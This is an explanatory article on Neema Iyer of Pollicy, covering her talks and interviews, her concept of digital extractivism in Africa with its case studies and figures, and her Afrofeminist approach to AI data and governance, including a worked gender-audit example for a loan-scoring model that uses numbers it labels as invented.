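# Neema Iyer's talks and interviews on feminist technology and African AI governance

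## Who is Neema Iyer, and what record is there of the talks and interviews?

Neema Iyer is a technologist and artist who founded Pollicy, a feminist civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda. Civic technology means software, data work and design meant to improve how citizens deal with public bodies. In talks, podcasts and interviews since about 2021, Iyer has argued that technology companies repeat colonial patterns of extraction in Africa, which she calls digital extractivism. She also wants African women's experience to shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how governments regulate it. Iyer has written research reports, but she has made a good part of her argument about AI in talks and interviews, and the record of these is uneven. For one prominent conference, it consists of little more than her name and photograph on the organiser's website.

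### From public health to Pollicy

Iyer grew up in Nigeria and took a master's degree in public health at Emory University in Atlanta, focusing on epidemiology and statistics. Iyer's work after that mostly involved mobile phones. In a professional biography, Iyer lists large mobile and digital projects across Africa for TTC Mobile (earlier called Text to Change) and Viamo (earlier VOTO Mobile), two organisations that reach people through text messages and recorded voice calls. Iyer moved to Uganda in 2013 and a year later was coordinating Text to Change's programme there, which included a project on access to clean water.

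Iyer then founded Pollicy. *Reflecting on My Journey as Founder and Leader* (Iyer, 2023) dates the founding to 2017, while an undated profile in The Benchmark gives 2016. Iyer's own date is probably more reliable. Iyer left Uganda in early 2019 and then ran Pollicy from abroad, with an office and some of the staff still in Kampala.

Iyer's fellowships began in 2021 with a practitioner fellowship at Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab. Stanford CCSRE's *Neema Iyer*, a profile from the university's centre for the study of race and ethnicity, gives the project's title as "Who runs the world? Data Governance in the African Context". The Stanford work led to *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams*, a study in which Iyer and several colleagues set out the idea of digital extractivism. In 2022 Iyer was also a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit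 behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI* describes a project on how common online gender-based violence against African women is, rather than on any particular AI system. Fairwork, which rates working conditions on digital platforms, lists Iyer as its principal investigator in Uganda.

Facebook, now Meta, named Iyer to its new Global Women's Safety Advisory Board in early July 2021. According to TechMoran's *Facebook appoints Uganda’s Neema Iyer on its Global Women’s Safety Advisory Board* (2021), the board had twelve members, and the company promised to consult them whenever it developed policies, products or programmes that affect women's safety. Iyer's speaker biography for a United Nations meeting in June 2025 still listed her role on the board.

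That seat and Pollicy's funding both matter for anyone weighing what Iyer says about platforms. In *Driving Feminist Data For Change*, a June 2021 profile for Forbes Africa, Gangji (2021) reported that Pollicy lived mostly on grants from large technology firms such as Facebook and Mozilla. So Iyer has criticised an industry that funded the organisation and asked for its founder's advice. This need not have softened the criticism. A year after the appointment, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published an interview with Iyer under the blunt title "Digital Extractivism in Africa Mirrors Colonial Practices". The connection is still a possible source of bias, but it also gives an adviser some view of how a company works that an outside critic lacks.

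Iyer handed over the directorship to Irene Mwendwa on 1 August 2023 and stayed on as an adviser and board member, in what Iyer called a "(small and distant) role". Iyer's public statements since then are therefore those of a founder and adviser, and may not reflect Pollicy's position.

### What Pollicy does, and how data work led to feminism

Pollicy does research, trains people in data skills and digital safety, and presents its findings in forms that people who never read reports might use. For *Create Your Kampala*, staff asked residents what they thought of public services, worked with them on murals that displayed the answers, and then brought local officials to discuss them. The organisation also studied how people with disabilities in four districts of northern Uganda used phones and computers, worked with local companies to publicise low-cost assistive devices, and printed its report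 in braille. *Digital SafeTea* is a browser game, with art by Iyer, in which players steer three characters through online risks. For a 2020 study of online gender-based violence, the team spoke to about 3,000 women in Uganda, Kenya, Ethiopia, South Africa and Senegal. AI was one of several technologies in Pollicy's work. According to its *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto*, 25 activists, lawyers, academics and human rights defenders discussed the future of African data at a two-day festival in July 2023. The agenda included AI, gender statistics and data governance.

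Iyer was an epidemiologist who wanted better public services, and the way governments and donors use data helps explain why she ended up running a feminist organisation. Both design programmes and allocate money according to what has been counted. *The Afrofeminist Power Dynamics of Data Governance for African Women* (2021), Pollicy's guest article for ICTworks, argues that African institutions collect too little data on gender and that analysts often interpret the existing data with bias, so planners overlook women's needs. Even basic figures are often missing for migrants and for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Better analysis cannot fill these gaps, because they arise earlier, when somebody decides whom to count and what to ask. Who gets to make those decisions is a question of power, and therefore a feminist concern.

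Iyer makes the same point about products. She told the magazine that Silicon Valley develops much of the technology and data, and that its designers do not have African women in mind as users. Without data on those women, she said, it would be "very difficult" to make platforms or policies that meet their needs. According to Gangji, Iyer worked in a technology sector in Uganda whose founders were mostly white men from the West.

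Accounts differ on when feminism became part of Iyer's work. Gangji writes that Iyer was already determined to look at technology through gender when returning to Africa. The Benchmark describes Pollicy as feminist from the beginning and gives two motives, frustration with services such as passports and healthcare, and research with the Feminist Internet Research Network on how digital spaces shut women out. Iyer's official biographies suggest a more gradual change. The one on the *Neema Iyer* page of Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, calls Pollicy a "civic technology organization" that improves dealings between citizens and government over public services, and mentions a "feminist lens" only for Iyer's own research. By 2022 the Mozilla biography described Pollicy as a "feminist civic technology collective" that studies the effects of new technology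 on society. In the 2023 farewell post, Iyer listed "embracing feminist internet" among the lessons of running Pollicy, which suggests that the commitment was not complete at the start.

Iyer's feminist approach to data was explicit by March 2021, when *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (Iyer, Chair and Achieng, 2021) presented data as a means for feminist movements to challenge imbalances of power. Afrofeminism is feminism that starts from the lived experience of African women, including the effects of colonialism, race and class. Nearly all of Iyer's public appearances that deal with AI came after that report.

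### The appearances and what survives of them

In the summer of 2021, Forbes Africa published its profile and Facebook announced its board. A second profile, *Neema Iyer*, followed in the Daily Monitor, Uganda's main independent newspaper, prompted by the Facebook appointment. Iyer sets out the arguments at greater length in an episode of *The Good Robot*, a podcast on feminism and technology; an interview with the arts and research platform Digital Earth; a session at the 2022 Mozilla Festival (MozFest), the Mozilla Foundation's gathering on the internet, AI and society; and the Stanford interview of August 2022. In June 2025, Iyer spoke in two sessions of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. The forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* lists Iyer among the speakers for the part of the programme meant for legislators. Iyer was also billed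 to appear at RightsCon and at Tech for Democracy, a Danish initiative, in 2021.

| Appearance | What survives |
|---|---|
| RightsCon, June 2021 | Access Now's listing of featured speakers |
| Forbes Africa, June–July 2021 | Profile by Gangji, with short quotations |
| Daily Monitor, July 2021 | Newspaper profile |
| Tech for Democracy, 10 November 2021 | Session abstract and speaker list |
| *The Good Robot* | Podcast episode |
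| Digital Earth | Published interview |
| MozFest, 2022 | Written summary by others |
| Stanford, August 2022 | Published interview |
| IGF, June 2025 (two sessions) | Speaker listing; the forum also posts session transcripts |

These records differ in how much they can establish. With a podcast or transcript, a reader can check the order of an argument, what the speaker conceded and what the host let pass. A published interview usually keeps the claims but may drop the hesitations. Someone else's summary shows what that person thought worth writing down, and its wording may not be Iyer's. A listing shows only that an organiser expected Iyer to attend.

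Misspelled names are a smaller problem in the press profiles, but they can make the profiles harder to find. Forbes Africa and TechMoran misspell Pollicy as "Policy", and the Daily Monitor captions its photograph "Neema Lyer".

### RightsCon 2021

Access Now runs RightsCon, an annual conference on human rights and technology. The 2021 edition took place online from 7 to 11 June, with 9,212 participants and 579 sessions. Access Now's page of featured speakers lists Iyer as executive director of Pollicy but does not name a session for her.

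Her most likely session is a fireside chat called "Protecting digital civic space: the role of technology in supporting democracy". Access Now's *RightsCon 2021 Outcomes Report* (2021) lists it among the most popular sessions of the week and describes a panel of the Danish foreign minister and experts from Facebook, Harvard, Reddit, Pollicy and Access Now. The report does not name the Pollicy expert. It was probably Iyer, because she is the only person from Pollicy on the featured speakers' page, which also includes the foreign minister and people from each of the other organisations. But the page shows only a selection of the speakers, so Pollicy could have sent a colleague.

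Even if Iyer sat on that panel, the written accounts record nothing she said. The Manila Times (2021) counted seven panellists and singled out Brett Solomon of Access Now, Miranda Sissons of Facebook and Jessica Ashooh of Reddit. De Leon (2021), in *10th year of RightsCon and 15 ways to save the internet*, lists Solomon's fifteen recommendations to governments. One was to resist "so-called data and digital sovereignty", which Solomon thought enabled authoritarian rule. Many people who worry about foreign control of African data would dispute that, so Solomon's list is not good evidence of Iyer's views.

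A second session is a weaker candidate. The outcomes report mentions "Co-creating Afrofeminist data futures", organised by the same Stanford centre that carries Iyer's fellowship profile, and the session's title closely resembles that of the report Iyer had published three months earlier. But the entry lists no speakers. Access Now's *RightsCon 2021 Media Kit* (2021) mentions neither Iyer nor Pollicy, though it says many recordings will be put on YouTube. A video of the fireside chat seems to have gone online. An aggregator site has an entry headed *protecting digital civic space*, with a running time of just under 66 minutes, but it doesn't list speakers either. That recording could settle who spoke for Pollicy and what they argued. Until somebody checks it, RightsCon 2021 is evidence of Iyer's standing in the field, but not of any particular argument.

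The Danish minister used the same conference to launch Tech for Democracy, which sought commitments from governments and companies on digital rights. The announcement from APC (2021), the Association for Progressive Communications, lists Iyer as a speaker in a one-hour Tech for Democracy session on 10 November about freedom of expression and gender justice, with speakers from Twitter, APC and the Numun Fund, which supports feminist technology. The speakers were to discuss a report that the United Nations expert on free expression had delivered the month before and propose ways to carry out its recommendations. Iyer's subject was "Afro Feminist Data". Because the text is an announcement, it shows what the organisers wanted Iyer to cover but not what the audience heard.

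### *Terms&Conditions* and the later podcasts

Iyer and Berhan Taye co-hosted *Terms&Conditions*, where they discussed digital rights in Africa. Taye also appeared among the RightsCon speakers as a senior adviser at Internews, a media development organisation. The show began before most of the interviews; its Covid-19 episode opens with a remark about how much the world has changed since the first season.

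Its episodes dealt more often with the state than with Silicon Valley. In one on surveillance, Taye and Iyer discussed how and why governments in Ethiopia, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda tap phones and read emails. They also covered the cameras that had gone up across Kampala and why South Africa's surveillance law was unconstitutional. In the episode on digital identity schemes, they talked about refugees who burn their fingerprints, and asked whether a data protection law is enough to make such a scheme safe and whether countries need one at all. These questions were unsettled in Uganda. At RightsCon 2021, Salima Namusobya, who directs a Ugandan organisation for social and economic rights, said advocates abroad were praising the country's identity system as a success while researchers in Uganda kept finding people it had excluded.

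The episode descriptions are mostly questions, so they are better evidence of what Iyer thought important than of what she concluded. They do suggest that she holds African governments responsible as well as foreign companies, which readers of the later interviews could easily miss.

After leaving the director's post, Iyer appeared on programmes about creative work and leadership. Iyer (2024), in *My conversation with Jerusha Govender*, describes a guest appearance on *Blank Canvas Dialogues*, whose host had also founded and left an organisation working with data and art. The listing for My Entrepreneurship Journey is undated and repeats Iyer's standard biography. The Her Media Diary episode *Achieving Digital Safety Through Creativity* credits Pollicy under Iyer with more than 100 projects and with training over 5,000 people, but these figures come from a guest introduction, not an audit.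 The episode's page is dated only "2 months ago", so it is unclear whether the episode came after the IGF sessions in June 2025. Those sessions are the most recent appearances with a firm date, and no appearances are confirmed for late 2025 or 2026.

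## What does Iyer mean by digital extractivism, and does the comparison with colonialism hold?

Iyer gave her clearest short definition in an August 2022 Stanford interview with Prabha Kannan. She describes extractivism as centuries-old colonial practices aimed at accumulating wealth and resources. Digital extractivism is the form that digitisation makes possible and "borderless capitalism" makes worse. *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (Iyer, Achieng et al., 2021), the study behind the interview, lists minerals, labour, data and even culture among the things a company can extract.

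### From diamonds to data

Iyer compares data today with diamonds in South Africa in the 1860s and with cash crops in West and Central Africa in the mid-1800s. She argues that colonial rule forced communities to mine or farm for buyers in Europe. The goods went abroad in bulk without passing through local markets, so processing and manufacturing developed elsewhere. Railways ran from mines and plantations to the ports and did little to connect African communities to each other. Iyer traces today's weak institutions, weak links between markets and persistent poverty to this pattern.

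On this account, technology companies build networks and apps as colonial powers built railways. They collect data and hire cheap labour in Africa, then make the product and keep the profit elsewhere. The official description of Iyer's MozFest session, *Digital Extractivism in the Global South* (2022), adds talent to the list of exports.

In Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, Iyer says the team arrived at the comparison by asking whether technology companies work as colonial powers did, and then listing practices that continue today. That is a reasonable way to develop an idea, but it is better for finding similarities than differences. The case studies all concern harm, so they cannot show how often a foreign company strengthens local industry.

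This weakness matters most for Iyer's claim that foreign firms "prevent the development of local tech ecosystems". In the Stanford interview, she follows it with the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo exporting coltan, an ore used in phones, but mining has little bearing on software. The 2021 study has better arguments. Start-ups with Western connections raise money more easily and can push African competitors out, and companies can treat code and data as private property that local developers may not use. But neither argument includes an estimate of how much bigger local industry would otherwise be.

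The history of a single company can support either side. Quartz's *White privilege is hurting black founders in African startups* describes Africa's Talking, a software firm that two Kenyans founded in 2010. They failed to raise money in San Francisco, but turned a profit a year later and raised $8.6 million in 2018. Foreign investors made it harder for the founders, but the company still grew.

### The nine forms

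The study divides digital extractivism into nine forms.

| Form | How it works | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital labour | Companies hire where wages are low and labour law is weak | Outsourced call-centre work in South Africa |
| Illicit financial flows | Companies move profits to avoid tax where they earn the money | Uber's roughly 50 Dutch shell companies |
| Data extraction | Companies collect and profit from personal data where legal protection is weak | Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service |
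| Natural resource mining | Countries export raw minerals and import finished goods | Congolese coltan |
| Infrastructure monopolies | Foreign firms build and dominate the networks that everyone else needs | Chinese-built telecoms and surveillance systems |
| Digital lending | Apps harvest phone data, charge high rates and shame people who pay late | Opera's loan apps |
| Funding structures | Foreign investors decide which start-ups grow and favour founders like themselves | Jumia, an "African" online retailer incorporated in Berlin |
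| Beta testing | Organisations try out systems on people who cannot easily refuse | Biometric registration of refugees |
| Platform governance | Companies set speech rules from abroad and enforce them badly in African languages | Violence in Ethiopia in 2020 |

Only some of these involve taking something away. Minerals, data and untaxed profits leave a country, but funding is more a matter of who makes decisions, and bad platform governance often means that a company has not spent enough. Iyer told Stanford that the list was "in no way exhaustive", and the study proposes intellectual property law as a topic for further research. A category this broad could cover almost any harm that involves a foreign company, so the argument depends on showing who benefits and who is harmed in each case.

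### Three cases

Content moderators in Kenya check posts against a platform's rules. The platform contracts the work to an outsourcing firm such as Sama, formerly Samasource, which can recruit from a large pool of young, educated people who need jobs. Workers hesitate to ask for more money because the client can go somewhere cheaper. They also seldom know how much their work is worth to the client, which makes it hard to bargain. Companies use the same arrangement to get data labelled for training AI. Iyer argues that companies exploit this cheaper labour while spreading impressions of what their AI products can do.

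The study reports that Samasource paid $9 a day for data labelling in 2018. It also reports that when Facebook compensated its American moderators for psychological harm, each received at least $1,000, while moderators outside the United States received nothing. Iyer apparently also said at MozFest that Facebook flew somebody in from San Francisco to oppose a union drive. The source is a Virtual Activism write-up that otherwise mostly repeats the official description of the session.

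Iyer and her co-authors accept that digital workers earn more than people in comparable traditional jobs, so they object to working conditions and the share of the value that workers receive. In this respect, digital work is very different from the Belgian Congo's rubber plantations, which they mention as a precedent. Addressing their complaint is also difficult for governments, because a country that demands permanent contracts and higher pay may lose the work to another. Pollicy's *Fair Digital Kazi Manifesto* (*kazi* is Swahili for work) applies the argument to ride-hailing and delivery as well as moderation and labelling.

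**Refugees in Ethiopia.** Aid agencies want to show that help reaches the right people, and fingerprints or iris scans seem to offer proof. The agencies lack technical expertise, so they bring in private companies. Refugees must register to receive help. Iyer told Digital Earth that a company might call this consensual, but people who did not agree "didn't get food". The study cites research by The Engine Room, a non-profit, which reported that some refugees thought the iris scans were checks for disease. Others feared that their data would reach the governments they had fled, although Ethiopian law forbade sharing it. If the system misidentifies someone, that person may lose aid, while the company has gained data, practical experience and good publicity.

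The point about consent is convincing, because nobody can freely agree to a scan when the alternative is hunger. The evidence of extraction is weaker, because the United Nations refugee agency, not a company, refused aid to people who would not register, and the case study names no company that profited from the Ethiopian scans.

After the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa was killed in Ethiopia in June 2020, hate speech spread on Facebook and violence followed. Kannan writes in the introduction to the interview that Facebook had not yet built an AI classifier for hate speech in Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to flag similar posts. Iyer does not mention the classifier in her answers. Kannan also cites the whistleblower Frances Haugen, who disclosed that employees had warned managers about the risk of violence.

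Without a classifier, a platform depends on users to report posts and on moderators to read them. But according to the 2021 study, Facebook had not published its rules in any widely spoken Ethiopian language, it had no full-time staff in the country, and nobody outside the company knew how many moderators could read Amharic or Tigrinya. The study reports that 166 people died and that the platforms amplified the violence, but it does not measure by how much. The killing itself had set off the unrest, so better moderation might have saved lives without preventing the violence altogether. If this is extraction, it is because Facebook gained users in Ethiopia while Ethiopians suffered the harm from a service it ran unsafely.

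### Where the figures come from

Iyer told Digital Earth that her team had struggled to find sources, and that some of those they found came from "questionable companies". Four of the figures she repeated in interviews need qualifying.

Iyer told Stanford that a white founder is 47,000% more likely to get funding in Kenya than in the United States. The study took the number from a 2020 newspaper article by Larry Madowo. It probably comes from an analysis by the entrepreneur Roble Musse. According to Quartz's summary of that analysis, white founders led 70% of the Kenyan start-ups that raised at least $1 million in 2018, while expatriates made up 0.15% of the population. Seventy divided by 0.15 is about 467, or roughly 47,000%.

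If that is the calculation, it uses no American figure and doesn't measure a founder's chances of raising money. That would require knowing how many white and black founders looked for money. The calculation also treats "white" and "expatriate" as the same group.

There is better evidence for the bias itself. TechCabal's *Nudges and shoves* reports that 17 companies raised $1 million or more in Kenya in 2019. Eleven of them had only expatriate founders, and one had only Kenyan founders. WeeTracker reports that start-ups with a foreign founder or co-founder took 87.8% of Kenyan start-up funding that year. It also reports that foreigners did not dominate Africa's other most active hubs in this way, so the Kenyan figure is a poor guide to the continent.

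Iyer said Huawei had built 50% of the 3G systems used by African operators and 70% of 4G networks. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China (led by Huawei) in bid to take over Africa's telecom networks* (2021) attributes the same shares to an Atlantic Council report. 256 Business News' *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets* attributes the 4G figure to Cobus van Staden, a South African researcher. The claim is plausible, but these figures may all come from one estimate, and neither article explains how the shares were calculated.

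Building a network is also different from owning it. TechCabal's *Should Africa be worried about Chinese tech dominance* (2022) says Huawei subsidiaries own up to 70% of 4G networks, which is a much stronger claim than Iyer's. Builders do gain some lasting influence, since firms that build a country's core network are well placed to win the contracts for upgrades, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Digital Silk Road and Africa's Technological Future*. But unlike a colony, which could not choose another ruler, an operator can still switch suppliers, at a cost.

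The range of 365% to 876% for annual loan rates comes from Hindenburg Research's *Opera*, an investigation of one company's four apps in Kenya, Nigeria and India. The loans lasted between one week and a month. One Kenyan app charged a fee of 16.8% for 14 days, which is 438% over a year. On a typical Kenyan loan of about $30, the borrower would owe roughly $5 in fees. Rates above 700% applied to people who paid late.

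Hindenburg had bet on Opera's share price falling, so it stood to gain from bad publicity. Opera told Techpoint Africa that the investigation contained numerous errors, but gave no details of how its apps worked (*Allegations against OPay's parent company Opera and its other lending platforms*). Hindenburg's evidence about Opera is fairly good, and includes test loans and the apps' own terms. But Iyer's claim to Stanford was about what "lendtech companies" charge in general, which this evidence does not show.

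Kenyan digital lending is also not mainly a foreign business. According to *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks and structural power*, partnerships between banks and mobile operators control most of the market, and a 2021 law on digital lenders had little effect on them. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers' privacy to recover debts* (2024) found that abuses continued and that there were similar complaints in Nigeria and India.

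Iyer said that Africa loses more to tax avoidance each year than it receives in aid, giving one estimate of $50 billion to $80 billion and another of $89 billion. For the first, the study cites the OECD's *Tax Transparency in Africa 2021* (2021), where the range covers all illicit financial flows from Africa. The second matches a figure of $88.6 billion from the UN's trade and development agency, which UN News' *Illicit capital robbing Africa and its people of their future* (2020) compares with $48 billion in aid. Such flows include false invoices for traded goods, corruption and theft, according to The Exchange's *Illicit capital flows*.

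The comparison with aid is right for illicit money in general, but the figures cover the whole economy, not just technology firms. They also measure the money that leaves, which is more than the tax lost on it. If a company hides $100 of profit from a country with a 30% tax rate, the treasury loses $30. Iyer told Digital Earth that many technology companies pay no tax and made the comparison with aid in the next sentence, so a reader could easily think those companies account for the whole sum. The Uber case does not provide a figure for technology firms in Africa either, because its revenue number combines Africa with Europe and the Middle East.

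### How far the comparison works

Data extraction does not use up a resource as mining does, because a company can copy data and leave the original in place. According to the study, however, companies still shut others out. Satellite images of African villages or records of what people search for may count as a firm's intellectual property, which denies African governments and developers access to them. This is a good reply, and it changes the remedy, since a government can demand access to the data or a share of the income from it instead of the data's return.

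Colonial powers also used force, whereas most people install an app by choice. Iyer and her colleagues argue that this choice means little without alternatives. In 2021, WhatsApp let users in the European Union opt out of new terms on sharing data with Facebook, while users in Africa and India had to accept them or stop using the app. WhatsApp then backed down, saying it had no plans to limit the service for people who refused. Users were still treated unequally, but the retreat suggests that they and regulators had more power than colonial subjects did.

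Foreign networks bring large benefits too. TechCentral's *Africa needs China for its digital development* (2024) lists healthcare, education and financial services among them, and notes that parts of the continent still lack backbone infrastructure and the money to build it. Chinese state banks approve loans faster than international lenders and attach fewer conditions. A mobile network also connects neighbouring towns, whereas a colonial railway mainly served the port.

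Iyer acknowledges these benefits. The study says that Chinese money filled gaps that Western donors would not. Speaking to Digital Earth, she praised remote work and said that social media had made it possible to talk about feminism in ways that were difficult a few years earlier. She objects to the terms on which the technology is provided. Free Basics brought people online in 28 African countries, but Facebook chose which sites they could use and kept the data. A service can be useful and still give its provider too much control. The benefits alone therefore do not refute the comparison with colonialism, but rejecting foreign technology would mean losing them.

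The comparison is weakest on who is responsible. Colonial rule had an identifiable government behind it, whereas the actors in Iyer's cases include American and Chinese companies, UN agencies and African businesses. One of her examples is the Ugandan motorcycle-taxi app SafeBoda, which shared user data with an American analytics firm, although the regulator later cleared it of wrongdoing. The study attributes such behaviour to local firms copying extractive habits, out of ignorance or to stay competitive, but ordinary commercial incentives would explain it just as well.

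African governments have choices, too. In *Africa's Digital Edge*, Bômont and Marangio (2026) describe governments that seek more suppliers and more local value while China, the United States, South Korea and India compete for their markets. That gives them some bargaining power, but it is limited because foreign rivalry and aid increasingly shape African AI (Okolo, 2026, *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*). In *Flows Before Borders*, Gagliardone (2026) objects to describing the continent by what it lacks and argues that twenty years of digital change justify a different description.

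Another MozFest 2022 session, "Decolonising AI? A View from the South", brought together scholars and civil society groups from developing countries. Virtual Activism reports that it drew attention to states and powerful domestic companies that were using talk of decolonisation and digital sovereignty to advance their own interests. Citizens freed from foreign control could then come under the control of local elites.

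Iyer's study criticises hate-speech laws that threaten free expression, internet shutdowns, and African governments that buy Chinese facial recognition systems. It also questions whether Kenya's data protection regulator is independent enough. But when Iyer told Stanford that there was an "urgent need for digital sovereignty", she didn't say who should exercise it or who could stop a government from abusing it.

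### Remedies

Iyer's main proposals rely on African countries acting together, because companies play one country against another. A company can leave one country over a labour law more easily than it can leave a continental market. Iyer suggests using the African Continental Free Trade Area, which covers 54 of the African Union's 55 members, to set common rules for digital trade and spread technical knowledge.

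The Malabo Convention is the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data. Iyer wants to revise it to address digital extractivism and sovereignty, and also to promote freedom of information and the flow of data across borders. These aims could conflict, because states often invoke sovereignty to keep data at home. Letting data move freely within Africa and setting common conditions for sending it elsewhere could reconcile them, but Iyer does not spell this out. As of September 2020, the treaty had not even taken effect, because it had only eight of the 15 ratifications it needed, according to the study.

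Iyer wants to strengthen consumer rights, which is a more immediate remedy, and the study recommends that civil society teach users what companies do with their data. Enforcement is harder. The study cites research that found none of seven major Kenyan lending apps complied with the country's data protection law. Iyer told Digital Earth that governments fine companies for breaking such laws but do little to help them comply. On tax, the study proposes taxing each multinational as a single business and dividing its taxable profit among countries according to where its real activity takes place. This would reduce the benefit of moving profits between subsidiaries.

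Iyer recommends that developers use risk assessments, public consultation and Afrofeminist frameworks centred on ethics. In the Ethiopian refugee camps, risk assessors would have to find out what happens to someone who refuses a scan or whom the system misidentifies. That is a practical test, provided the agency must act on the findings. Hate speech is harder to address with these proposals. The study suggests that companies, governments, academics and citizens write content moderation rules together, but a platform could adopt excellent rules and still have nobody who can read Amharic. Neither the study nor the interview proposes a minimum number of moderators, or a working classifier, as a condition of operating in a country.

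## What does Iyer's African feminism ask of AI?

Iyer explains her feminism most fully on *The Good Robot*, in an interview that Mackereth published as *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy*. To her, feminism means a woman's freedom to be who she wants, look for opportunities and pursue her dreams. She finds the usual definition, equality with men, "a bit tricky" because men are not equal to each other. A poor man in Uganda has far fewer opportunities than a rich one, so she asks which man a woman is supposed to equal. In the Digital Earth interview, she adds that freedom includes living without fear.

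Defenders of equality can fairly reply that a woman can want the same legal right to own land as any man without taking one particular man as her model. But the two definitions can lead to different judgments about a technology. If police cameras recognise women's faces as accurately as men's, they treat both sexes equally, yet a woman who stays away from a protest because they could identify her has lost some freedom. The drawback of Iyer's definition is that freedom is harder to measure than a difference between two groups.

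Afrofeminism ties this freedom to African women's own history. Iyer objects to the phrase "woman of colour" because it implies that a "colourless woman" stands at the centre of the movement. If feminists start from African women instead, colonialism becomes one of the main things to explain. Iyer suggests that men and women may have been more equal in some places before Christianity and Islam changed local norms. AI4D (2023), a background paper on data for AI that Iyer reviewed, credits the idea of Afrofeminism to the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale.

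This history can affect AI systems through land titles. *Encoded Biases and Future Imaginaries* (Borokini, Nyamwire and colleagues, 2022), a Pollicy paper that Iyer co-wrote, notes that the laws restricting women's ownership of land are often relics of colonialism. If a lender treats land as a sign of creditworthiness, its software will give women lower scores, even if the developers weren't thinking about gender.

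"African women" is a broad category too. In her Goethe-Institut essay *What does the future of feminist AI look like?*, Iyer writes that there are many African feminisms, some particular to one region. The gap between men and women in mobile internet use also varies by country. In 2019, it was 13% in South Africa and 48% in Uganda, according to data that Iyer and colleagues cite in *Afrofeminist Data Futures*.

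### How AI comes to fit women badly

Iyer likes to believe that most designers mean well, but they build for the conditions they know. A programmer in Silicon Valley may test an app on a fast connection with people who read English. In Uganda, the same app can use more data than people can afford, or fail to load on an older phone.

Many African women are not online. Iyer told Mackereth that between 30% and 50% of Ugandans had internet access. Across sub-Saharan Africa, according to her 2021 report, women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. If 30% of adults are online and there are as many women as men, a gap of that size means that about 37% of men and 23% of women are online.

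People who are offline leave few records for an AI system to learn from. The biggest African datasets Iyer has come across belong to phone companies, most of them foreign-owned. Official statistics do not fill the gap. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Data2X, which works on gender statistics. Across 15 African countries, the study found figures broken down by sex for only 52% of the indicators relevant to gender.

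Governments then buy systems from foreign vendors under what Iyer, in her Goethe-Institut essay, calls "murky procurement contracting", and the public learns little about how the algorithms work. Citizens and campaigners usually react after a government has bought the technology. Iyer wants them to say beforehand what they need, what data that would require and which systems they would refuse.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that women would be better off if the data included them, because it is sometimes safer to be missing. One activist told Iyer's team that trans people need data for society to accept that they exist, but the same records could help someone find and harm them. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* borrows the term "paradox of exposure" for this problem and recommends that African women have full control over their personal data. That would protect them better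 than simply collecting more data, but would make it harder to assemble the large datasets that many AI systems need.

### The research behind the argument

Iyer told Digital Earth that *Afrofeminist Data Futures* drew on conversations with about 40 feminist movements. The published report records 20 interviews and four online focus groups, covering 20 countries, in English, French and Portuguese. Both accounts could be right if the focus groups included the other movements, but the report does not give the number of participants. The researchers also listed more than 120 feminist organisations, found through their own contacts, an advisory board of five organisations and online searches.

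Every movement interviewed used social media in its work, but using data was harder. One organisation had collected its own data but had nobody with the skills to process it. Others depended on national surveys that donors pay for every four or five years. An Angolan activist said searching Google for almost any subject brought up Brazilian sites. Several people distrusted official figures. According to the paper, police can show a fall in sexual assault by sending women home when they try to report it.

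The study is good evidence of what organised feminists need, but weaker evidence of what women who are offline need. The researchers held their focus groups online and found participants partly through people they already knew. One interviewee called internet access "a bit bourgeois" and described those on the call as privileged.

Pollicy's *Engendering AI* (2021) deals with AI more directly. This 22-page overview covers how Africans were using AI, what helped or hindered its development, and the ethical concerns for women. It describes an industry still based in North America, Europe and Asia. The podcast's reading list credits the report to three of Iyer's colleagues, not to Iyer, who made an artwork with the same title.

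Iyer did co-write the sequel, *Encoded Biases*, which relies on existing literature. Borokini and colleagues describe both benefits and threats, but give the threats more space. Their examples of benefits include CHIL AI, a Ugandan company whose chatbot offers medical consultations and referrals, and which they say has served more than 700,000 women in over ten countries. On threats, they cite an International Monetary Fund projection that AI and other digital technologies could eliminate 11% of jobs held by women. They point out that such analysis mostly covers formal jobs, whereas most economic activity in Africa is informal. The projection may therefore be a poor guide to what African women will lose.

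### A gender audit, with an example

Iyer's most specific proposal is a yearly gender audit of any AI system a country introduces, to check how it has helped and harmed women, minorities and other marginalised groups. She did not say on the podcast who would do the audit, what they would measure or what would follow from a bad result.

The following example of a loan-scoring system uses invented numbers to show what those choices involve, but the concern is real. *Navigating the Intersection of AI, Data Protection, and Gender in Africa*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports criticism of South African loan algorithms for bias against women and people of colour.

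Suppose a lender trains a model on the phone records of 10,000 past borrowers, 7,500 of them men. The model learns that people who buy a lot of data and call many numbers tend to repay, so women who share a phone or can afford little data get low scores. In the first year, the lender approves 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women.

An auditor should look into that difference, but it does not prove that the model is unfair, because the rejected women might have been less likely to repay. The lender's records do not show whether they would have repaid, since they never got loans. So the auditor asks the lender to make small loans to 100 men and 100 women chosen at random from those the model rejected. Seventy of the men and 88 of the women repay. If the lender's approved customers also repay 88% of the time, the model has been rejecting women who were as likely to repay as the people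 it accepted. The lender could then stop treating low data use as a sign of risk and consider other evidence, such as a record of saving with a local group. The next audit would show whether the change had worked.

Approval rates would still miss women without phones, who never apply and so would not get a loan even if the scores were perfectly fair. They also wouldn't show whether a loan helped the borrower, and it may not at a rate like the 438% a year that one Kenyan app charged. Auditors using Iyer's idea of freedom would have to ask borrowers whether the loan had given them more choices or just more debt.

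Auditors would also need to know which customers are women. A participant in one of the *Afrofeminist Data Futures* focus groups said that phone companies record this when people register a SIM card, then deny having the figures when researchers ask. A voluntary audit could fail if companies withheld this data, so auditors would need a legal right to see company records.

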